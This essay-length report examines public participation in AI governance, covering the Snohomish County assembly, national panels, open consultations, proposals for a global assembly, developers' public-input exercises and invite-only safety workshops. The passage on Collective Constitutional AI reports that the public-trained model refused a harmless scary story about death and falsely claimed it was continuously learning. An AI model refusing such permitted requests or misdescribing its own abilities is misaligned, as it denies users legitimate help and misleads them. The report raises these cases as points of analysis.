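Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, 4,000 of them with degrees. If 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others volunteer, the pool contains 240 graduates and 120 non-graduates. A simple draw from it would tend to produce an assembly that was two-thirds graduates. Quotas solve this by reserving 60 of 100 seats for people without a degree. However, they only correct for traits that the organisers measure, and the 120 non-graduates who volunteered may be much more interested in AI, or more hostile to it, than the 5,880 who didn't. In Snohomish the organisers balanced the group by age, gender,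 race, ethnicity and geography. Barrett and Greene do not mention attitudes to AI. One member told KNKX that she joined because she was "very against AI", and another was a software engineer who used it every day, but two examples are not enough to tell whether the group's mix of opinions matched the county's.

Even if everyone accepted the invitation, chance could exclude small groups. If a minority makes up 3% of the population, a simple random sample of 100 people has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members. With ten separate minorities of that size, the chance of missing at least one is nearly 40%. In a sample of 29, the chance of missing any particular one is 41%. A quota can guarantee a seat, but 3% of 29 is less than one person, and one member can hardly speak for everyone who shares a trait.

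Members also drop out. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the size of the Snohomish assembly as 40 residents, but that is the number Civic Genius recruited. Only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. The quotas applied to the original 40, so if the 11 missing people were mostly shift workers or carers, the final group was less representative than the one the lottery produced. The organisers tried to prevent dropouts by providing childcare and paying each member $500, which for about 40 hours is $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage.

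### What the authorities did with the recommendations

The Snohomish members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations. The members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

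A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, and not to replace whole departments, received 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. The high threshold makes the approved list more likely to reflect common ground, but it let six people keep a popular proposal off the list. The final report lists such proposals separately, as having "broad support".

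The county council asked for this advice, voting 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly (HeraldNet, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, 2026), though Civic Genius had already been looking for places willing to try one. Members of the assembly were due to present their report on 8 July 2026, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised their work within days. That recognition doesn't commit the council to act on the recommendations. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the project, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away. An evaluation may eventually show what became of them. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America as the evaluator, but FIDE also advised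 on the assembly's design, so it will partly be judging its own advice.

Belgium held a national panel on AI in early 2024, while it had the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met for three weekends to develop a citizens' view of AI in the EU. EU negotiators had agreed on the substance of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, but the panel could still hope to influence how governments applied the law or what they did next. Belgium can't make EU law alone, so its government could only offer to pass on the panel's views.

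The UK's People's Panel on AI had even less connection to a decision. In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for invited governments, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a nonprofit that campaigns for a public say in decisions about data, brought together 11 members of the public to follow the AI Fringe, a series of open events held around the summit. The panel called for a global body to govern AI and a larger role for citizens in British AI policy. The government had not commissioned the panel, so it had no obligation to reply. The panel was also small. A simple random draw of 11 people has a roughly 72% chance of including no one from a given group that makes up 3% of the population. The panel is therefore better evidence that people without technical training can follow the debate and form views on it than it is evidence of what the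 British public thinks.

When a government does something similar to what an assembly recommended, it can still be hard to show that the assembly influenced the decision. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with online platforms, and their proposals included a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill to create a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety. But other advisers had also recommended similar bodies, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

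The clearest successes come from subjects other than AI. In 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change. In France, a 150-member climate convention worked for months and produced detailed proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. The Irish question was narrow enough for a yes-or-no vote, and voters made the final decision rather than politicians who could pick the proposals they liked. These differences probably mattered more than the quality of deliberation. Very few of the 35 Snohomish recommendations could be put to a yes-or-no vote.

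### Who answers an open consultation?

An open consultation is cheaper than a citizens' assembly. The government publishes questions or a draft, and anyone may comment before a deadline. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations. The American one concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the models run on so that anyone can use or modify them.

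| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with open weights | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 published |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 58% | Individuals, 36% of those published |
| What followed | A report that did not show how the comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days after closing, with the structure and content of the draft | A published response and a temporary expert group |

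How people come to take part in a consultation matters more than what share of the population does. Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for reaching less than 1% of their populations, but the Snohomish assembly also reached far less than 1%, with about 33 members per million residents, compared with roughly 19 submissions per million in Australia. People who answer a consultation select themselves, and no quota corrects for this afterwards. In the American consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models. Much of the public may agree with them, or people who like open models may have been more likely to hear about the consultation.

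The governments also made it hard for newcomers to contribute. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not link to it from the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Only one of the 73 responses came from someone classed as an individual. Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. During its consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used an automated system to claim welfare debts unlawfully. This may have made people more willing to respond.

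Open consultations have an advantage over lotteries because anyone with relevant evidence can submit it. The Insurance Council of Australia and the software company Salesforce both made submissions, and a lottery would be very unlikely to select anyone who could speak for either. The disadvantage is that organisations with paid staff can respond to every consultation.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, meaning that none really changed its policy because of the comments. This seems right for Colombia and the United States. Colombia's ministry told them that its staff had analysed the comments and added the relevant ones to the final document, but the document doesn't indicate any changes. The conclusion is harsher on Australia, where the government replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up the temporary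 expert group after respondents asked for specialised oversight. This group of specialists was the most visible result of the public consultation, but it was a modest response, since it lasted only until September 2024.

### Approval for decisions already taken

Some critics suspect that authorities use these exercises to gain approval for what they have already decided. A council that wants to buy software can ask residents how it should use AI, receive a list of safeguards, and then say the purchase has public support. This can work without anyone lying or rigging the lottery, because residents are never asked whether the council should use AI at all.

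Snohomish provides some evidence for this suspicion. When members received a list of AI tools that the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, licence plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to 911 operators, one of them asked, "Why are we here if they're already using this". The remit was about how to use AI. Hillary Moralez, who had arrived hoping to "stop everything", told KNKX she now understood that this was "completely not an option". What she heard may have changed her mind, or she may just have learned what the remit allowed. When others raised the environmental cost of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the subject, and they had to write their proposals in their own time. The organisers eventually agreed to print these as an appendix.

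Some of what happened there doesn't fit the suspicion. Mead admitted that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government staff were using AI, so the council can't have been seeking approval for a plan it knew well. One group of members also wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15%, and others preferred a 5% limit. The critics will have been right if the council adopts only the recommendations that staff already follow, but if it makes rules like these binding, the county might have to drop some existing tools.

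An authority could make the charge easier to test by publishing its plans before the assembly meets and delaying new contracts until it has replied to the assembly. Observers could then compare the plans before and after. Colombia made such a comparison possible by releasing a draft, and the result was unfavourable, which gives some support to public doubts about consultations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has found that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

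Kyi and colleagues propose a bolder remedy, "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a company may use their data, for instance to train an AI model, and on what conditions. That power would put an assembly near the top of Arnstein's ladder. The design is speculative and untested, and someone who objects to the use of their data might not accept that 60 strangers can consent for them.

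Assemblies also disband, so their members are in a poor position to check what the authority does next, whereas unions, parties and local campaigns can keep complaining for years. The Snohomish members evidently saw this problem, since they proposed an oversight board that would keep working after the assembly ended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related argument that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary groups chosen by lottery and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people behave together.

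### Proposals for a global assembly

All these exercises were local or national, whereas a catastrophic failure could harm people anywhere. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data, which ran the British panel, is its interim secretariat. On 31 July 2026, a few weeks after the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, setting out practical steps the UN could take to support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The toolkit could lead to many similar local discussions, though governments at the UN would still have to decide whether to take them into account.

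Hélène Landemore has argued for a global assembly chosen by lottery since at least 2023. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang cited a worldwide tradition of participation that includes Swiss open-air assemblies, New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. These examples of ordinary people governing are encouraging, but most are local meetings that people choose to attend, so they are weak evidence for how a global lottery would work. In her August 2026 essay in Noema, Landemore would ideally combine a global assembly with local referenda, which worked in Ireland, but she settles for an online consultation because time is short. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's collection, studied online participation under the Obama administration and in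 Singapore. They warn that it can produce a lot of engagement but little influence unless an institution commits to using the results.

A global citizens' assembly is at least feasible. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting one up, though its first subject was climate change.

### Could rival governments trust an assembly?

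In September 2026 Landemore and Tang gave a new argument for a global assembly, that it could help the United States and China slow AI development together. American companies say they can't slow down because China would win, and each government fears that the other would take advantage of its restraint. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists took from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave and be certain of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

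Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each government, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 75%. On this view, the two governments need assurance about each other rather than a world authority to force them. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires both verification, which outside evaluators would provide, and a witness whom all sides find credible, which would be a citizens' assembly.

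The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, a government does better by racing even when it is certain that the rival will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead which might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. Officials who expect AI to bring lasting military superiority and think disaster unlikely will disagree. After talking to officials around the UN General Assembly, the political scientist Ian Bremmer concluded that neither side is willing to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). That doesn't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because distrust can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt too.

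Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. But she thinks a workable pact would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. Enforcement works in both games. A penalty of 2 for racing would reduce the prize from 5 to 3, making a shared slowdown the better choice again, but somebody would have to impose that penalty on a superpower.

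It's also unclear what an assembly could witness. Its members can't inspect a data centre or tell from a training record whether a company has broken a limit, so they would have to rely on evaluators. Xiyue similarly wants assemblies to leave technical incidents to specialists. If Beijing suspects that an American evaluator is hiding something, it has little reason to be reassured by a hundred laypeople who heard the evidence from the same evaluator. An assembly would be more credible on questions such as what level of risk people in many countries would accept. Its answer could give both governments a standard that neither they nor any company had written, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was following that standard.

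Someone also has to convene the assembly. Landemore and Tang want it to be independent, which makes the UN an awkward host because governments run the UN. A private foundation could pay, but Beijing and Washington would each be suspicious of a foundation from the other's country. The organisers would also need to invite people in China, where the government could block the invitations, and persuade Americans that the Chinese members could speak freely. If the lottery followed world population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 Chinese members and 4 Americans, and the US Senate would be unlikely to treat the result as impartial.

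The remaining hope is that governments would listen to their own citizens. If an assembly recommended a slowdown after months of study, "China would win" might become a less convincing excuse, particularly if the assembly's Chinese members had also voted for the slowdown. But this pressure works through elections and a free press, so it would be stronger on the US government than on China's. American opponents of a slowdown would notice this quickly, since they say they fear a restraint that binds only their own side.

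## What happened when AI developers asked the public?

AI developers can act on the public's views faster than governments can, because their own staff write the rules that their models follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run public input exercises since 2022. They mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, and rarely asked whether or how fast to build a more capable one. In every case the company kept the final decision.

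### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. One principle is "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." During training, an AI model picks whichever of two answers to the same prompt better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to give answers like those picked. In an older method, paid workers choose between the answers. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), written principles have the advantage that the public can read and debate them, whereas the workers' choices are opaque.

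In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write the list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment. A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which its tools could not track. (Huang and colleagues give the number as 1,002, although the two opinion groups they describe add up to 1,094.)

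The organisers admitted only people who had read news about generative AI in the previous four months and had discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In pilots without this filter, they had received many nonsense submissions. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But reading about AI and discussing it takes more interest than having heard of one chatbot, so the participants probably cared more about AI than most Americans.

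The organisers asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and said they would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Participants could vote on rules and propose new ones, but the organisers had already decided that there would be a chatbot. The organisers also removed some proposals as irrelevant, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution would not enable the model to do that. This was sensible for the experiment, but it meant the training method limited what the public could ask for.

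### How Polis finds agreement

The organisers collected the votes with Polis, open-source software that governments and citizens' groups have used to map opinion on contentious subjects. It works in six steps:

1. The organisers enter some seed statements as examples. Here there were 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. In this version they could add their own statements after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
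3. Moderators remove duplicates and statements that are hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible. This left 275.
4. The software treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement. It then flattens this space into a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, a technique that preserves as much of the variation between people as possible. People who vote alike end up close together.
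5. A method called k-means clustering divides the map into groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until nobody changes group. In this case it produced a group A of 708 people and a group B of 386.
6. For each statement, the software estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies these probabilities together.

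The result is the statement's group-aware consensus, or GAC. With two groups, the formula for a statement *s* is:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. The three invented statements below show why the score differs from counting votes.

| Statement | Support in group A | Support in group B | Support overall | GAC |
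|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Third | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |

The first two statements are almost equally popular overall, but the second scores much higher because both groups support it. The organisers ranked the real statements by GAC and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two lists would be comparable in training. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

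*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That is a little unfair, since group B had only 35% of the participants and could keep out any statement that most of its members disliked. But a minority that doesn't form its own group on the map has much less protection. If 20 members of group B belonged to a small religion and all rejected a statement, they would lower the group's support by only about five percentage points. Polis groups people by how they vote on everything, which may have little to do with their religion.

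Another drawback of looking for agreement is that it excludes the proposals people dispute. One proposal was for the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another was for it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed because the groups disagreed about them. The successful proposals included "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", which give a model very little guidance.

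Huang and colleagues find the low level of polarisation encouraging. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. But people who agree that an AI should be "kind, honest, objective, and helpful" may still disagree about what it should do when the honest answer is unkind. The participants did not rank the principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the model to resolve such conflicts. The method would therefore be of limited use in deciding whether to release a model, which requires people to weigh a benefit against a danger.

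### What the public's rules did to the model

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's. It placed more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

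The lists also differ on the subjects that worry AI safety specialists. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles cover subjects such as threats to humanity, self-preservation and the desire for power. The public wanted an AI that would not control humans or threaten humanity, but none of its principles mentions an AI trying to preserve or copy itself. The participants may not have cared about this, or they may not have thought of it. More briefing from specialists would have helped to tell which, but the process included very little.

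Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the standard model, by a margin equivalent to it winning about 53 comparisons in 100. However, the table of results labels this score "harmfulness", and if that label is correct, the finding is reversed.

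The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test whose questions don't include enough information to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a particularly large improvement on disability. This supports the knowledge argument for participation, since the public seems to have noticed something the company had neglected. But Anthropic trained only one model on each list, and Huang and colleagues couldn't directly measure whether a model was following its principles. The experiment therefore can't show which principle, if any single one, made the difference.

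Some of the public model's answers were better than the standard model's and some were worse. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it wasn't, whereas the standard model said it had no view on controversial claims. But the public model refused to tell a scary story about death, evidently because of a principle in favour of the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it said it was learning continuously and getting smarter, while the standard model correctly said that it did not improve over time. Huang and colleagues present this as a sign that the public model followed a principle about learning from mistakes, but the answer was false, and the same constitution required truthful answers.

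Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise as a way "to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development." Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one, but it did make one change to a product. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, it reported adding a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. The exercise therefore had some real influence, though much less than participants might have expected after reading that their rules would directly instruct the chatbot.

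### OpenAI's Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes of methods for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in Noema that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The programme did lead OpenAI to set up a Collective Alignment team, which The Decoder reported would develop a system for collecting public feedback and building it into OpenAI's models.

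OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's main exercise, which concerned the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English, but could write in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good response.

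OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is at best an indirect endorsement of the Model Spec. Many of the rules are vague enough to support several rankings, and OpenAI admits that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it applied them. The model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like. OpenAI's staff also chose the prompts, so the result doesn't cover subjects they left out.

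OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this preference. Reading by hand is slower and would become impractical with a million participants. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the people whose views they were supposed to express.

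The proposals then went to an internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's results, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the party, politician or topic, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
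- Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it had intended to allow this anyway, but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The participants got a clarification, but OpenAI rejected or postponed their more substantial requests. OpenAI had also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the highest rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, include those against contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm. The public therefore has less influence over the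 rules most important for safety than over other rules.

### Who could stop the erotica?

The postponed proposal shows how little a survey result influences a company compared with other pressures. In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Five months later the company shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*).

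The staff and investors may have been right. OpenAI had acknowledged that participants judged erotic responses without having to consider children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Participants might have changed their minds after a weekend of hearing about both. But OpenAI did not ask them again, while the investors could influence the company with their objections without being asked.

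### Keeping the disagreements

OpenAI has since published more of the participants' reasoning. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for responses to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that had been written beforehand. The ratings ran from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so people who expected OpenAI to train on them would have had a reason to exaggerate.

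One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted a response without moral commentary, while others wanted it to consider gender equality. The full dataset includes both requests. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For this prompt, it kept the requests to consider gender equality and use a neutral tone, but dropped the request to leave out moral commentary. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

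To test how well the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores better predicted the combined ranking of everyone who saw a prompt, matching it on about 75% of the pairs. A chatbot that follows the criteria will therefore regularly give individual members of the group responses they like less.

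OpenAI's partial remedy is to let users adjust a model's personality and other defaults. This works for tone or political balance, but a rule about helping with biological weapons has to be the same for every user, so people who disagree about it still need a way to settle it together.

### Discussion groups and mass interviews

Meta's Community Forums resembled a citizens' assembly more closely, because participants talked to one another. Landemore gives the main figures in her Noema essay. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Participants met online in small groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual reality platform. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants, on generative AI. Participants discussed subjects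 including how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data.

The Stanford lab is known for a method called deliberative polling. Organisers recruit and survey a sample of people meant to represent the population. Participants then read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts before answering the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how their views changed after they learned more, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's rankings could measure. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, provided users know about it. Landemore thinks the forums proved that public deliberation can work on a large scale. However, she does not mention any Meta product that changed as a result, and she calls the two forums on AI "one-off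 pilots measuring sentiment".

In Anthropic's largest exercise, held in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped it would do. According to Landemore, they came from 159 countries, spoke 70 languages and completed the interviews within a week. No human research team could have done this, and an interviewer, unlike a questionnaire, can ask people to explain their answers. The users did not talk to one another and had no decision to make. Anthropic (2026) reports that many of them feared losing their jobs or their ability to think for themselves, and that educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking decline.

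These 81,000 people all used Claude, and interviewing more users would not reach the people who don't. The margin of error for a random sample of the world that large, about 0.3 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. Anthropic's later research suggests how much leaving out non-users could matter. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, using quotas and weights to match the population. Among people who did not use AI at all, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work. Of those daily users, 46% worried about dependence on AI, compared with 62% of people who never used it at work. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, so interviewing only users would probably underestimate support for a slowdown.

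Anthropic called this survey the first time it had "spoken to the general public", although its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) had described the people who wrote that constitution as "members of the American public". The survey included a new question, in which participants chose the three measures they thought would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. The most popular were making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%), while 27% chose slowing AI's development for safety. The other 73% did not necessarily oppose a slowdown, since they may have preferred three other measures. When Anthropic published the results in June 2026, it pointed to its proposals for mandatory safety testing and for giving governments the power to block dangerous releases, but it did not claim that the survey had led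 to them.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution?

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with contributions from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who use the model. She sees this as a failure of will, since she thinks Anthropic had already shown in 2023 that public input can work and can make a model less biased. She wants Anthropic to open the next revision to the public as part of a wider global consultation.

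The 2023 experiment makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that asking the public is impossible, but the company may not be able to simply repeat it. Polis produces a list of separate sentences, while the new constitution is a long document that explains the reasons for its rules and how they fit together. A thousand people can't write such a document by voting on one sentence at a time, but they could comment on a draft or decide what Claude should do in particular cases where two principles conflict. Huang and colleagues suggested that future exercises use specific cases and let participants deliberate.

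OpenAI's process is also internal, but more of the company can take part. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. People outside the company can send feedback, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response, but only employees approve the text.

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new head of global affairs, has said that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances", according to Gardels in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. Cuéllar previously helped design Engaged California, a state-run platform for public deliberation. His statement is compatible with leaving the constitution to Anthropic's staff, provided legislatures decide what the company may build. Johannes Himmelreich, who wants existing institutions to govern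 AI, might well accept that arrangement, but it depends on laws that mostly don't exist yet.

### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI did not simply adopt what participants wanted, mainly because participants judged one response at a time, while a rule applies to millions of conversations. A political message written for one undecided voter may look harmless, but a system that writes a different message for every voter in a country could be used to manipulate an election. Nobody would notice that risk by ranking four responses to a single prompt. OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended and whether a change would work in practice.

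A company may also want control because it is responsible for the result. One stated aim of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which a widely hated or illegal feature could endanger. If legislatures make developers liable for harm, as nearly half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey wanted, developers will have another good reason to refuse rules they think are dangerous.

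These reasons justify checking a survey result, but they don't show that only the company should check it. The internal review that protects the public from political manipulation can also protect the company's revenue, and outsiders can't see how much weight each consideration received. Participants could learn about large-scale effects, as members of citizens' assemblies do, and then vote again. An independent body could decide whether a proposal was unsafe or only unprofitable. OpenAI accepts that more deliberation and expert advice should come before larger changes, and that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate.

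Most of the public would probably welcome an outside check on AI companies. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

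## Who is invited to technical safety meetings, and what does a closed door cost?

Americans may trust independent experts more than AI companies, but the two groups often meet at the same workshops, which most other people can't attend. Organisers say choosing the guests makes discussion franker and more useful. Critics suspect it also helps people in the field avoid some awkward questions.

### How organisers choose their guests

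FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, runs a series called the Alignment Workshops. The first brought 80 machine learning researchers to San Francisco in February 2023, according to FAR.AI's page on the series, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 150 researchers at the April 2025 workshop, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 300 that December. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) each report about 200 people.

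Anyone may ask to attend by filling in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which covers their job, their research interests and whether they currently do AI safety research. A link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists academic publications, is "highly preferred". According to the form, all events are invite-only and applicants should not expect a reply, but it doesn't explain how FAR.AI weighs the answers. The nurse who wanted to attend the release workshop would have to leave much of the form blank. The virologist could list plenty of publications but would have to answer no to the question about safety research.

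It is also unclear who chooses the attendees. The event page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists a programme committee of five, with one member each from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, FAR.AI and the Collective Intelligence Project, and one who works for both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. The page doesn't say whether they chose the audience as well as the talks. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London workshop, reports that roughly 15% of the applicants from the writer's research fellowship were invited, or about four people. The fellowship had itself accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants.

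FAR.AI publishes recordings of the talks and summaries that name the speakers, so outsiders mainly miss the conversations. But the newcomer thought the conversations were "where the real value was".

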